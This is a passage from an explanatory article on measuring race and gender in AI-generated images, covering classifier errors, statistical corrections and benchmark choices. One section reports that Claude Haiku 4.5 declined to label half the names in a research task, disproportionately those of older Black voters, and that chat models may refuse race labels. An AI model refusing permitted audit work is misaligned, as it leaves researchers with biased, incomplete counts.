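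The 19 viewers recruited by Wei and colleagues had similar trouble. Each labelled 300 generated faces, 50 for each of six groups, by first impression. They labelled Middle Eastern faces Indian more often than Middle Eastern, and were almost equally likely to label a Latino face Latino or Middle Eastern. Duerksen and colleagues had given up counting Hispanic faces in magazines for much the same reason.

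If viewers split evenly between two labels, neither is correct, and a better classifier won't help. Wei and colleagues dealt with this by merging Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern people into a group called "Others". This makes the labels more reliable, but a generator that never draws a Latino person can then get the same result as one that draws many. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the merged groups already face persistent discrimination. Another option is to have several people label a sample and publish how their votes were divided, which at least shows readers where the labels are uncertain.

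### Missed faces and missing people

Some errors occur in detecting faces, before the classifier runs. Detectors trained on photographs, for example, often fail on drawings. Szasz and colleagues (2022) faced this problem in *Measuring Representation of Race, Gender, and Age in Children's Books*, because 80% of the images in children's books are illustrations. They marked 5,403 illustrated faces by hand to train a new detector. Their detectors for illustrations found 2.5 times as many faces in the test images as Google's standard one. They also trained a classifier on 980 faces from the books, and it was 34% more accurate on race than a FairFace model.

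A generated picture may have no detectable face, for example because it is a cartoon or the person is hiding their face. Wei and colleagues discarded such pictures and generated replacements. For neutral prompts, they replaced at most 1.8% of any model's pictures. For "a fearful person", they replaced 20.7% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 29.1% from Wan2.1, a Chinese model, largely because several models drew people with their hands over their faces. If the women covered their faces more often than the men, replacing those pictures would raise the share of men. The team reports that negative emotions, including fear, produce more male faces, and for these two models the replacements could explain some of that increase.

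Software can also make the opposite mistake and label a picture that has no usable face. The annotators working with Lyu and colleagues couldn't determine a gender in 12.5% of the pictures, because these showed nobody, several people, or someone's back. CLIP gave all of these pictures a gender, since it picks whichever caption fits better. FairFace, which runs a face detector first, left 71.6% of them unlabeled. At these rates, CLIP would produce about 125 meaningless labels per 1,000 pictures, and FairFace about 36.

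DeepFace does the same when its face check is off, as it was in Gupta and Brown's audit. Its documentation suggests this setting for low-resolution images. The program records a detection confidence of 0 for a picture without a face, so an auditor can find and remove these pictures. Gupta and Brown's report of a face in every picture is hard to believe, because SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which they audited, also produced many of the pictures that annotators in the other study could not label.

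### Programs that decline to answer

A program can look more accurate by skipping the hard cases. Lyu and colleagues tested a version of CLIP that discards any picture whose gender score is below 90%. It labelled only 19% of the clear pictures, and 98.2% of those labels were correct. Another version, also designed to skip uncertain pictures, labelled 66% of the clear ones but labelled only 37.4% of the women correctly.

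Chat models that can read images may refuse to state a person's race, because some developers train them to decline such requests. Refusals would bias a count if they were more common for some groups than for others. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, found such a difference in a related task, guessing people's race from their names. They gave several programs the names of about 18,000 North Carolina voters and compared the answers with the race each voter had reported.

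The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 was right about 89.3% of the voters it labelled, but it labelled only half of them. A conventional program called pyethnicity labelled everyone and was right 78.5% of the time overall, and 90.0% of the time on the voters Haiku had labelled. Haiku's apparent advantage came from leaving out difficult names. The voters it left unlabelled were disproportionately older Black voters. Rewording the instructions could reduce the number of missing labels, but every version that did so also lowered the accuracy of the labels Haiku did give.

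These numbers are for names, not faces, so they don't measure how often a model refuses to label a picture. Still, they show why an auditor who uses such a model should have people label the pictures it declined. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the refusals were spread evenly.

### Measuring skin colour instead

Some researchers measure skin colour instead of race or alongside it. The oldest scale still in common use is the Fitzpatrick scale, which a dermatologist developed to classify how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. It has six types and distinguishes light skin more finely than dark skin. The Monk scale, developed by the sociologist Ellis Monk, has ten shades and covers dark skin better. Google has adopted it for research on skin-tone bias.

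With either scale, someone has to decide which shade is nearest. When Mucher and colleagues tried sampling colours from pictures, they found neighbouring Monk shades hard to tell apart. They used CIELAB instead, a system that describes any visible colour with three numbers. L\* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, while a\* runs from green up to red and b\* from blue up to yellow.

Their program finds the skin in a picture, averages the colour of its pixels and converts the average to CIELAB. It then works out the hue, as an angle around a colour wheel where red is 0° and yellow is 90°, and the chroma, or strength of the colour:

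hue = arctan(b\* / a\*)

chroma = √(a\*² + b\*²)

Skin with an a\* of 12 and a b\* of 18 has a hue of about 56°, somewhat nearer to yellow than red, and a chroma of about 22. A separate formula combines lightness, hue and chroma into one number for how different two colours look. People can't see a difference when that number is below 1.

Measuring skin tone with a program avoids arguments about which shade is nearest, and anyone who runs the program on the same picture will get the same result. But the program measures the colours in the picture, so shadows and lighting affect the result. A generated woman's skin will have a higher L\* (lightness) beside a window than in a dim bar.

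Skin colour also can't replace race as a measure. Faces that Gemini labelled Black had an average lightness (L\*) of 31.5 in pictures from one generator and 50.1 in pictures from another. A count by race would not show this difference, which is a good reason to measure both.

### Grouping faces without labels

Clustering avoids assigning a race to each face. A program turns each face into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar faces have similar lists. It then groups the faces whose lists are close to each other. In their 2023 audit, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues generated portraits from prompts that named an ethnicity and a gender, clustered the portraits, and then checked which clusters the pictures for each occupation were closest to.

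Clustering the images can show that pictures of chief executives fall into fewer groups than pictures of cashiers, without anyone deciding each cashier's race. But to describe who is in a group, the researcher has to look at the faces or the prompts used to generate them, and ends up using the familiar gender and race categories again.

Clusters also can't separate people whom the embedding doesn't distinguish. Wei and colleagues measured this by comparing the distance between two groups' average embeddings with the spread inside each group:

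S = d / √(½ × (σ₁² + σ₂²))

Here d is the distance between the two averages, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads. S was between 5.96 and 7.02 for each pair of groups among White, Black and Asian faces, so these groups hardly overlapped. It was between 0.11 and 0.48 for Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces, so their averages were much closer together than typical members of the same group are.

Wei and colleagues took the embeddings from FairFace's own race classifier, so the result explains why FairFace confuses these groups but doesn't show that another program would. They take it as evidence that the problem isn't specific to FairFace, but the study with human viewers supports that conclusion better.

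### Limits set by companies and the law

Some large companies have stopped selling these labels. In February 2020 Google dropped "man" and "woman" from the labels its Cloud Vision service gives to people in pictures, and told customers that nobody can infer a person's gender from appearance. Microsoft announced in June 2022 that its face service would no longer estimate gender, age or emotion, because customers could use such labels to stereotype or discriminate against people. It gave existing customers a year to stop using them. A researcher who wanted to repeat An and Kwak's count of press photographs today would have to use a different program with different errors.

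Open-source programs such as FairFace and DeepFace are still available, and a general-purpose model can sometimes do the labeling. Mucher and colleagues got race labels from Google's Gemini by asking it to choose one category for each picture.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that use biometric data to categorise individual people by inferring their race, religion, sexual orientation or certain other sensitive traits. Gender is not on the list. The ban exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, including images, and the European Commission's guidelines mention one reason for such labelling, which is to check that a dataset represents all demographic groups equally. A researcher who labels a lawful collection of advertisements to report group totals therefore seems to be allowed to do so under this rule. Photographs of real people also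 fall under EU data protection law, which places extra restrictions on data that reveal racial or ethnic origin.

Generated faces should raise fewer problems, because the Act defines biometric data as personal data about a natural person, and an invented face normally isn't a real person's. The definition could still cover a picture that reproduces a real person's likeness.

The US Constitution also restricts how public bodies classify people by race. Mucher and colleagues argue that these limits apply when a government uses race to distribute benefits or burdens, and that courts have treated classification differently when it is used to investigate discrimination. Investigators already test landlords and employers for racial bias, for example. On this view, a school district could commission a count of the faces an image generator produces before buying the generator. Requiring the company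 to meet racial targets would be much harder to defend legally, since a court could regard that as forcing the company to express a message.

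## How far do labelling errors distort a count, and can they be corrected?

If an auditor knows a classifier's recall for each group, simple arithmetic shows how its errors affect a count. Let p be the true share of women, a the recall for women and b the recall for men. The faces labelled female are the women the classifier gets right, who make up p × a of all faces, plus the men it gets wrong, who make up (1 − p) × (1 − b):

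observed share = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b)

Suppose recall is 97% for both women and men. If half the faces are women, 48.5% of all faces are correctly labelled female and 1.5% are men mislabelled as female, so the count gives the true share of 50%. If only 5% of the faces are women, the correct labels make up 4.85% of all faces, but the mistaken ones make up 2.85% because there are many more men to mislabel. The observed share is then 7.7%, about one and a half times the true share.

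If half the faces are women and recall for men is 99%, the observed share of women is 50% when recall for women is also 99%, but 40.5% when it is 80%. Two generators that each draw equal numbers of women and men could get these two results from the same classifier if one draws women who are easier to recognise. The gap of 9.5 points would then come entirely from the classifier's errors.

Error rates that stay the same can't produce such a gap. If two generators have the same pair of recalls, a and b, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by a + b − 1. With recalls of 80% and 99%, a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 7.9. Wei and colleagues use this argument to defend one of their findings. Their software for rating attractiveness was wrong on 23% of female faces and 9% of male ones, but they point out that this difference alone can't explain why its ratings changed by 13.9 points between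 neutral and angry faces. To explain that change, the errors would have to vary with the emotion.

### Why small groups can also come out too small

When a classifier mislabels the same proportion of each group, the smaller group looks bigger than it is. Berry, Sirianni and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating group properties in online social networks with a classifier*, simulated a network in which 20% of people belonged to a minority and the classifier mislabelled 20% of each group. The observed minority share was around 30%.

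Real classifiers often do worse on the smaller group, which can reverse the effect. One cause is that the software picks the likelier label for every face. Suppose a classifier gives each of 100 faces a 30% chance of being Black and a 70% chance of being White. If those probabilities are right, about 30 of the people are Black, but the software labels all 100 White.

Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, found this problem in a commercial file of American voters, which predicts race from details such as names and addresses. In North Carolina, where voters state their own race when they register, the file's share of Black voters was 28.2% lower than the self-reported share. More than half of the shortfall arose because the predicted probabilities that voters were Black were too low, and the rest came from choosing the most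 likely label for each voter. Leaving out people below a confidence threshold made the undercount worse.

An and Kwak's cut-off of 0.7 may have had a similar effect, although we can't measure how large it was from a file without faces. Dong and colleagues recommend adding up the probabilities instead of the labels where possible. In the example above, that gives the right answer of 30. This method only works if the probabilities are accurate, which an auditor still has to check against human labels.

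### Working back to the true share

Rearranging the formula gives the true share from the observed one:

p = (observed share + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

For the generator with an observed share of 40.5%, the corrected share is (0.405 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.395 / 0.79, or 50%. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and statisticians call it the Rogan-Gladen estimator.

The correction gets less reliable as a + b approaches 1. At exactly 1, the labels contain no information. For example, a classifier that labels 60% of women and 60% of men female will label 60% of any collection female, whatever the actual share of women. When a + b is close to 1, the formula divides by a very small number, a + b − 1, which magnifies any error in the observed share. With DeepFace's recalls for unhappy women (11.3%) and for men (98.5%), that number is about 0.1, so an error of one percentage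 point in the observed share becomes an error of about ten points in the corrected one. Berry and colleagues found that recalls above 80% gave reasonable estimates, but that the results quickly became noisier at lower recalls.

The recalls are also estimates, and a small test leaves them uncertain. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to correct GPT-5.4's judgments of whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar points. In a test on 164 pairs of comments, the model correctly labelled 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. If those were a classifier's results for women and men, an observed 40% share of women would be corrected to 43.8%, with a margin of almost five points from the uncertainty in the recalls alone. Counting more images wouldn't reduce that margin. The study accounted for this uncertainty by drawing new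 recalls at random 10,000 times, from the range consistent with its test results, and recalculating the answer each time.

Counts of very small groups are the hardest to correct. Suppose 1% of a generator's faces are Black, and the classifier recognises 95% of them but also labels 2% of everyone else Black. The observed share is 2.9%, and two thirds of the faces behind it aren't Black. If the observed share happens to be 1.5% in a particular sample, the formula gives a negative number of Black people. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study that looked for pregnant women in police reports of car crashes, includes a warning that the corrected count becomes meaningless when only about one report in a thousand is a real case. The study therefore applied the correction only to reports that an earlier stage had picked out, 78.2% of which were real cases. An auditor of images could do something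 similar by having people check every face that the classifier labels Black, plus a random sample of the others to find the ones it missed.

### Three groups at once

With three groups there is one equation for each label. Berry and colleagues write them all together as

m = C·p

where p is the list of true shares, m is the list of observed shares, and C is the confusion matrix with one column for each true group. Multiplying m by the inverse of C, which reverses the effect of C, recovers the true shares.

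Here is an invented confusion matrix for the software that An and Kwak used on brands' Instagram pictures:

| True group | Labelled White | Labelled Black | Labelled Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 95% | 1% | 4% |
| Black | 10% | 85% | 5% |
| Asian | 8% | 2% | 90% |

If W, B and A are the true shares, the equation for the Black label is 0.01W + 0.85B + 0.02A = 8.9%. Solving it together with the other two gives these results:

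| Apparent race | Observed | Corrected | Rescaled 2010 census |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 74.2% | 76.0% | 80.0% |
| Black | 8.9% | 9.2% | 14.4% |
| Asian | 16.8% | 14.8% | 5.6% |

The invented classifier mislabels 15% of Black models, but correcting for its errors barely changes their share. Missing those models lowers the share by 1.4 percentage points, while labelling some White and Asian people as Black raises it by 1.1. An and Kwak's conclusions still hold after the correction, with Black models appearing much less often than expected from the census and Asian models much more often.

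Since the matrix is invented, it's more useful to ask how large the errors would have to be to overturn those conclusions. For the true share of Black models to match the census, the software would have to mislabel 38% of Black faces while never labelling anyone else Black. That is possible but unlikely. Labelling errors could more easily account for the Asian surplus, which would disappear if the software labelled 12% of the White and Black faces Asian. The software's overall accuracy would then be about 89%, only slightly below the 90% that An and Kwak cite.

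No matrix of this kind can correct for Latino models, because it has no row for them.

### A test on generated images

Testing the correction in practice requires knowing the true count. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, paid crowd workers to label generated faces by hand. About 9,000 faces came from each of two generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator. These two, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, were trained on photographs of celebrities and took no prompts. Another 2,000 or so faces came from Stable Diffusion, with prompts such as "A photo with the face of a person".

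The team then ran classifiers on random batches of 400 faces, averaged the results over 30 batches, and applied the formula to the average. They call the method CLEAM, for Classifier Error-Aware Measurement. These are four of the results for gender:

| Generator and classifier | Recall, women | Recall, men | True share of women | Observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, ResNet-18 | 94.7% | 98.3% | 64.2% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
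| StyleGAN2, VGG-16 | 80.1% | 91.9% | 64.2% | 53.2% | 63.6% |
| Stable Diffusion, "an individual", CLIP | 99.8% | 97.5% | 18.6% | 20.3% | 18.7% |
| Stable Diffusion, "a person", CLIP | 99.8% | 97.5% | 54.8% | 55.6% | 54.8% |

Teo and colleagues report errors as a percentage of the true share. In the top row, the observed share is 3.2 points below the true share of 64.2%, an error of 4.98%, which the correction reduces to 0.62%. They also had the GAN faces labelled for black hair. Across both attributes and both GANs, classifiers with average accuracies between 84% and 97% produced errors of 4.98% to 17.13% before correction and at most 1.83% after it.

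CLIP was 98.7% accurate on average, but its uncorrected errors on Stable Diffusion reached 9.14%. Because that figure is relative to a small share, it amounts to only 1.7 percentage points. The wording of the prompt mattered far more, since by the crowd workers' labels women were 18.6% of the faces for "an individual" and 54.8% for "a person".

The reported VGG-16 result seems too accurate. Putting the published recalls and the observed 53.2% into the formula gives 62.6%, not 63.6%, so the remaining relative error would be about 2.4% instead of the reported 0.93%. Even so, the correction reduces an error of 11 points to less than two.

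Teo and colleagues also mixed real photographs in known proportions and tried attributes that are harder to classify. When 90% of the photographs showed people in one of the two age groups, a classifier with recalls of 74.9% and 85.2% put only 69.0% in that group. The corrected figure was 90.5%. But the correction doesn't always help. When half the photographs showed people with black hair and the recalls were nearly equal, the uncorrected count was right at 50.0%, and the corrected one was 50.4%.

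The team argues that these errors cast doubt on earlier research on fairer generators, some of which reported improvements of only 0.32% to 2.35%, less than the smallest error the team found on the GANs. This is slightly overstated, because if a classifier makes the same errors on the old and new generators, a small improvement in the observed share still reflects a real and larger one. The doubt is justified if the new method also changes what the faces look like, since the classifier's recalls could then change too.

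CLEAM also reports a range for the true share, but calculates it as if the recalls were known exactly. The range is therefore too narrow unless the recalls were measured in a very large test.

### Correcting the total with hand labels

Prediction-powered inference corrects a count without using recall at all. The auditor has people label a random sample of the images from the audit itself, then checks how far the classifier's total for that sample is from theirs. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, subtract that difference from the classifier's result for all the other images:

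corrected share = classifier's share − (classifier's share in sample − human share in sample)

Suppose a classifier labels 40.5% of 10,000 generated faces female. People label another 500 faces from the same generator and find 252 women. On those 500 faces, the classifier labels 50 of the women male and two of the men female, so it counts 204 women. That is 40.8% of the sample, against 50.4% by the human labels, a shortfall of 9.6 points. Adding the shortfall to the original 40.5% gives a corrected share of 50.1%.

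The 95% margin depends on both sets of images:

margin = 1.96 × √(v₁ / n + v₂ / N)

Here n is the number of hand-labelled images and N the number of others. With female labels counted as 1 and male labels as 0, v₁ is the variance of the classifier's label minus the human label across the hand-labelled images, and v₂ is the variance of the classifier's labels on the other images. In the example, the margin is 2.9 points. The 500 hand labels alone would give a margin of 4.4 points, and it would take about 1,170 hand labels to bring that down to 2.9.

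Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, work out how many hand labels a study needs. Their rule uses R², the squared correlation between the classifier's labels and the human ones. An R² of 0.65 means that the auditor needs about 65% fewer hand labels than without the software. The rule applies to a refined version of the method called PPI++, which gives the software less weight when its labels are poor. This table applies it to a generator whose faces are half women, with a target margin of three points and a very large number of other images:

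| Recall, women | Recall, men | R² | Hand labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | No software | – | 1,070 |
| 97% | 97% | 0.88 | 120 |
| 80% | 99% | 0.65 | 380 |
| 68.7% | 98.5% | 0.50 | 540 |
| 11.3% | 98.5% | 0.04 | 1,020 |

The last two rows use DeepFace's results for Stable Diffusion 2.1's images of happy and unhappy women. DeepFace is nearly useless on the unhappy women, so people have to do almost all the labelling.

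An audit can realistically collect a few hundred hand labels. *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (Pournaki and Olbrich, 2026) used 1,000 to correct an AI model's labels on more than 17 million German tweets. The two researchers labelled the 1,000 tweets separately, disagreed on 256 of them, and settled the differences by discussion. The correction adjusts the count to match the labels they agreed on. In an audit of faces, it would adjust the count for an unreliable label such as "Hispanic" in the same way, but the margin of error wouldn't reflect how often people disagree about that label.

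The method makes no assumptions about the classifier, but the hand-labelled images have to come from the same source as the rest. An auditor who labels only the portraits can't use the result to correct a count of crowd scenes.

### Do error rates carry over?

Measuring recall once and reusing it would save the time of hand-labelling images from every generator. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), which compares corrections for AI models that grade other models' answers, the recall formula allows this as long as the grader makes the same errors on every model. Prediction-powered inference needs new labels for each model.

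Recall is at least a better figure to reuse than precision, the share of faces with a given label that belong to that group. In *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms*, Meertens, Diks and colleagues (2020) compared corrections based on each, for official figures such as the number of houses with solar panels, which a program can count from aerial photographs. Precision gives the smaller error when the hand-labelled sample comes from the same population as the count, but a biased answer when the group's share has changed since the sample was taken.

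Suppose a classifier correctly labels 80% of women and 99% of men, and an auditor tests it on a generator whose faces are 30% women. Women make up 97.2% of the faces labelled female and 8.0% of those labelled male. The auditor then uses these two percentages to correct the count for a new generator whose faces are 50% women. If the classifier's recall for each group is unchanged, the observed share of women is 40.5%, and the correction raises it only to 44.1%. The recall formula gives the true share of 50%.

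However, recall measured on a test set applies to an audit only if the women in the test look like the women in the audit. Teo and colleagues compared recalls on real photographs with recalls on the hand-labelled GAN faces, and the two were within about two percentage points of each other for all four classifiers. This was a favourable test, because the GANs had learned from the same kind of celebrity photographs that the team used to measure recall. CLIP's recalls also stayed similar on Stable Diffusion's faces, but those came from a few simple prompts that asked for a face.

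DeepFace's results vary much more. Sambandham and Schön found that it labelled gender correctly in 95.7% of portraits from FLUX, while *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* found the much lower recalls for women from Stable Diffusion 2.1. Choosing one figure over another can reverse the direction of a correction. In Gupta and Brown's audit, DeepFace labelled 22.7% of the people drawn by Stable Diffusion 2.1 female. If the auditor assumes a recall of 95.7% for both groups, the corrected share of women falls to 20.1%. With the recalls for happy women and for men, the corrected share is 31.5%. With the recall for unhappy women, it is above 200%, which is impossible, so that recall can't apply to the whole set.

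The figures for happy women are the better choice because they come from the same generator, but nobody knows how many of the women in Gupta and Brown's pictures were smiling. Because recall depends so much on expression, a borrowed figure gives only a rough range. Auditors who want an exact correction should label some of their own images.

### How much of a published result survives?

Even without knowing the recalls, an auditor can work out the largest possible error. Each mislabelled face changes the count by one, so an observed share can't be wrong by more than the overall error rate. It will be wrong by that much only if all the errors go in the same direction.

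Gupta and Brown reported that 76.4% of 8,000 pictures showed men. One of the two researchers agreed with DeepFace's labels on 48 of 50 pictures, an error rate of 4%, but with so small a sample the true rate could be as high as about 13.5%. At that rate, the share of men would be about 63% if every error was a woman labelled male, or about 90% if every error was a man labelled female. The published margin of 75.1% to 78.7% covers only random variation in generating the pictures.

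The low end of the wider range is more plausible, since DeepFace rarely mislabels men. A true male share of 63% would imply a recall for women of about 64%, slightly below DeepFace's result for happy women. Gupta and Brown argue that only an implausibly large error, all in one direction, could account for the male majority. Other tests of DeepFace do show errors mostly in that direction, but an error that large is indeed implausible. For the true split to be even, the software would have to mislabel more than a quarter of all the pictures, and the chance of finding two or fewer errors in a random 50 would then be about one in 25,000.

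Correcting for labelling errors also changes the figures very little for jobs with the most lopsided gender split. If 3% of the programmers are labelled female and DeepFace correctly labels 64% of women, the true share of women is still below 5%.

The male majority in historically female jobs is much less secure. DeepFace labelled 57.6% of the people in these jobs as men and 42.4% as women. If it recognised only 64% of the women, the true share of women would be about two thirds. With its slightly better recall for happy women, the share would still be 61%. Gupta and Brown's most surprising finding could therefore be a product of the software, which would also explain why other audits haven't found it.

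Another reason to doubt the differences between models is that the check of 50 pictures included only about a dozen from each of the four, too few to show whether DeepFace was equally accurate on all of them. The observed share of men was 77.0% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 81.0% for SDXL. If the true share was 70% for both and DeepFace never mislabelled a man, recalls for women of 77% and 63% would produce those results. That difference of about 13 points is small next to the 57-point gap between happy and unhappy women. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's observed share was 70.1%, and its larger difference from SDXL is harder to explain by labelling errors. If 65% of the people from both models were men, the recalls for women would have to be 54% for SDXL and 85% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

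Labelling some pictures by hand could settle whether SDXL really generates more men than version 1.5. If about 30% of the people pictured are women and DeepFace performs as it did on happy women, people would have to label roughly 600 of each model's 2,000 pictures for prediction-powered inference to reduce the margin of error on the difference to four points.

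## What should a count be compared with?

Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, made 50 pictures of "a scientist" with each of four image generators. The share of women was 0% for Stable Cascade, 4% for SDXL, 32% for Meta's Emu and 76% for DALL-E 3. Whether any of these shares is skewed depends on the reference distribution, which is the set of group shares we compare the count with.

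Hammad and Sowah tested for equal numbers of women and men. Emu drew 16 women out of 50, which is too few by that standard, because if women and men were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1.5% of the time. But they also cite a figure of 30% for women's share of researchers, which would give 15 women out of 50. They don't say whether a generator should match that share or an even split.

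Official figures don't provide a single benchmark, because they vary with the place and with who counts as a scientist. Women were 31.1% of researchers worldwide in 2022, according to TWAS's *Women remain underrepresented in scientific organizations*, and 40.8% of scientists and engineers in the European Union in 2025, according to ERA Portal Austria (2026). They are 52.5% of the EU's wider science and technology workforce. Gupta and Brown used a US category with 48% women, which combines fields as different as physics (about 20%) and psychology (about 75%). That 48% is close to women's share of all employed Americans (47.6% in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics).

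Researchers can also compare a count of a model's pictures with a count of the pictures it was trained on. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) did this for Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*. Women appeared in 33.4% of a sample of training pictures whose captions mentioned a scientist, and in 25.6% of the model's pictures of scientists, averaged over four wordings of the prompt.

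Each gap below is the generated share of women minus the reference share, in percentage points:

| Reference | Women | SDXL (4%) | Stable Diffusion 1.4 (25.6%) | Emu (32%) | DALL-E 3 (76%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | −46 | −24 | −18 | +26 |
| US scientists | 48% | −44 | −22 | −16 | +28 |
| EU scientists and engineers | 40.8% | −37 | −15 | −9 | +35 |
| Training pictures | 33.4% | – | −8 | – | – |
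| Researchers worldwide | 31.1% | −27 | −6 | +1 | +45 |
| US physicists | 20% | −16 | +6 | +12 | +56 |
| US psychologists | 75% | −71 | −49 | −43 | +1 |

SDXL draws too few women whichever reference we choose. Emu's share of women could be 43 points too low, about right, or 12 points too high, depending on the reference. That share comes from only 50 pictures, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points and is compatible with both the world figure and the European one. DALL-E 3 draws far too many women unless the user meant psychologists.

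### The case for each reference

Equal shares are the simplest target. They require no statistics, so an auditor can use them even for a prompt like "a happy person", and they don't treat any group as the default. But for race, the target depends on the software's list of labels. An equal share for Asian people is 25% if the labels are White, Black, Asian and Hispanic, but 43% with FairFace's seven labels, because three of those are East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian.

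Many audits compare their counts with equal shares, such as an even gender split. In their 2026 survey of the field, Smith and colleagues found that researchers rarely defended such targets. They argue that equal shares ignore how common each group is, and that a developer could reach 50/50 while still serving one group badly. They also criticize researchers who treat real-world statistics as the ideal without explaining why.

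National population figures make sense for a public body that serves a whole country, but less sense for a product used worldwide. An and Kwak's comparison of global brands with the US census had the same weakness. National figures also stay the same whatever the prompt, so every job gets the same target.

The workforce in an occupation is a suitable comparison for a textbook or news illustration, where readers may take the picture as information about who does the job. Generators often don't match the workforce. Smith and colleagues cite a 2023 test by Naik and Nushi in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within five percentage points of the US figures. The main objection to matching the workforce is that it reproduces the effects of past exclusion. Mucher and colleagues point out that 5% of US lawyers are Black. If a child asked for six lawyers from a generator that matched that figure,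 none of the six would be Black about 74% of the time.

For that reason, Mucher and colleagues ask whether models should show an "aspirational future" instead. A school might well want this, but someone has to choose the target proportions. The school could start with the proportions among people now entering a field, but women are only 35% of science graduates worldwide, according to UNESCO's *Status and Trends of Women in Science* (2025), and many people would aspire to a higher share.

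Another option is to compare the count with the intended audience. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it eventually wants pictures from underspecified prompts to reflect the user's location. Meta's Emu already seemed to do something similar when Hammad and Sowah used it through WhatsApp. With a Pakistani phone number, 86% of its pictures of a politician contained a Pakistani flag, and with a Ghanaian number they contained a Ghanaian one. Matching the user's location is reasonable if the user wants a local politician, but a phone number is a poor guide for a student in Accra who is writing about Germany. An auditor with one phone number would also measure only what users in one country get.

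Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, let the user choose the target proportions and record that choice. Their system queries a language model for suitable statistics, such as the racial breakdown of doctors, with sources and a confidence score. It then divides the pictures among prompts such as "a doctor who is Asian" in those proportions. If the language model finds no reliable figures, the system uses equal shares of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, unless the user sets another mix.

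Anyone can then see the target and argue with it, which is an advantage over a hidden rule in a company's system prompt. But the confidence score comes from the same language model as the figures, so it is a poor check on them. Nizam and Davis also set some targets by race but measured all the results by skin tone, so they can tell whether skin tones shifted in the expected direction but not whether the pictures met a racial target.

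### Does a model exaggerate its training data?

Training data is a poor standard for judging a generator's output, because any skew in the data would count as correct. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used software to label nearly 200 million people in a large collection of captioned web pictures. About 42% were labelled as men and 35% as women, with the rest unclear or mixed. In pictures whose captions contained crime-related words, the share of people labelled as Middle Eastern was about three times its usual level. A generator that matched this collection perfectly would reproduce that association.

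A comparison with the training data is more useful for finding out whether a model adds skew of its own, which researchers call bias amplification. Seshadri and colleagues measured it for 62 occupations. If G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures of a job and T is the percentage in the training pictures, amplification is:

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

If women are 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% of those the model draws, their share is 25 points from an even split in the first case and 40 in the second, so the amplification, A, is 40 − 25 = 15 points. Averaged over jobs and prompt wordings, Stable Diffusion 1.4 appeared to amplify the imbalance by 12.57 points.

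Seshadri and colleagues argue that most of this comes from an unfair comparison. Their prompts never mentioned gender, whereas 59.5% of the training captions indicated it with a gendered word, a pronoun or a name. Captions also tend to indicate gender when it is unusual for the job. They did so for 68% of the women mechanics but only 30% of the men. Women were 17.6% of all the mechanics, but only about 9% of those whose captions didn't indicate gender. A model that matched its training data should therefore draw about 9% women for "a mechanic".

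The team recalculated amplification with captions that were more like the prompts:

| Comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the job | 12.57 points |
| Only captions without gender | 8.66 points |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 points |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 points |

The 0.68 figure slightly understates amplification, because many of those captions state a gender and the model nearly always follows them. For captions that don't state one, amplification was 2.05 points. The averages also leave out any job where the majority switched from one gender to the other. For example, the 12.57-point average excludes supervisors, who were 65.2% women in the training sample but only 13.7% women in the model's images.

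Someone who types "a mechanic" still gets a smaller share of women than the training pictures contain, so whether the model or the captions are the cause makes little difference to the user. The cause matters to developers, because adding pictures of women mechanics may achieve little if all the new captions say "female mechanic". Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble what people type.

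Later writers sometimes repeat only the first half of this result. Smith and colleagues give the drop in women's share of engineers from 25% to 10% as an example of amplification, but leave out that women were already 10% of the engineers in pictures whose captions didn't mention gender.

Girrbach and colleagues tested the link on a larger scale, with 742,000 pictures from two early versions of Stable Diffusion. For each of more than 2,000 roles, they compared women's share of the generated pictures with their share in LAION-400M, the collection they had labelled. The two models had learned from parts of a different collection, LAION-5B, which the team expected to be similar. A straight line through the results explained about 64% of the variation between roles. This is good evidence that much of the skew starts in the data, but it doesn't rule out amplification, because a model that doubled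 every imbalance would also produce a perfect straight line.

### A census comparison by job, place and surname

Mucher and colleagues published the most detailed comparison with US population figures in November 2026. Their prompts named a job ("a person who works as a…"), a place ("a person from…") or a surname ("a person with the last name…"), with 50 examples of each. They picked examples in which each racial group was well represented, then made 100 portraits per prompt with each of three generators, or 15,000 per generator. They used Gemini to label the apparent race of each person and compared the shares for every prompt with census data for that job, place or name.

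These are the mean total variation distances, which give the proportion of portraits that would have to show someone from another group to match the census:

| Prompts | Flux Schnell | Imagen 4 Fast | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 0.330 | 0.313 | 0.420 |
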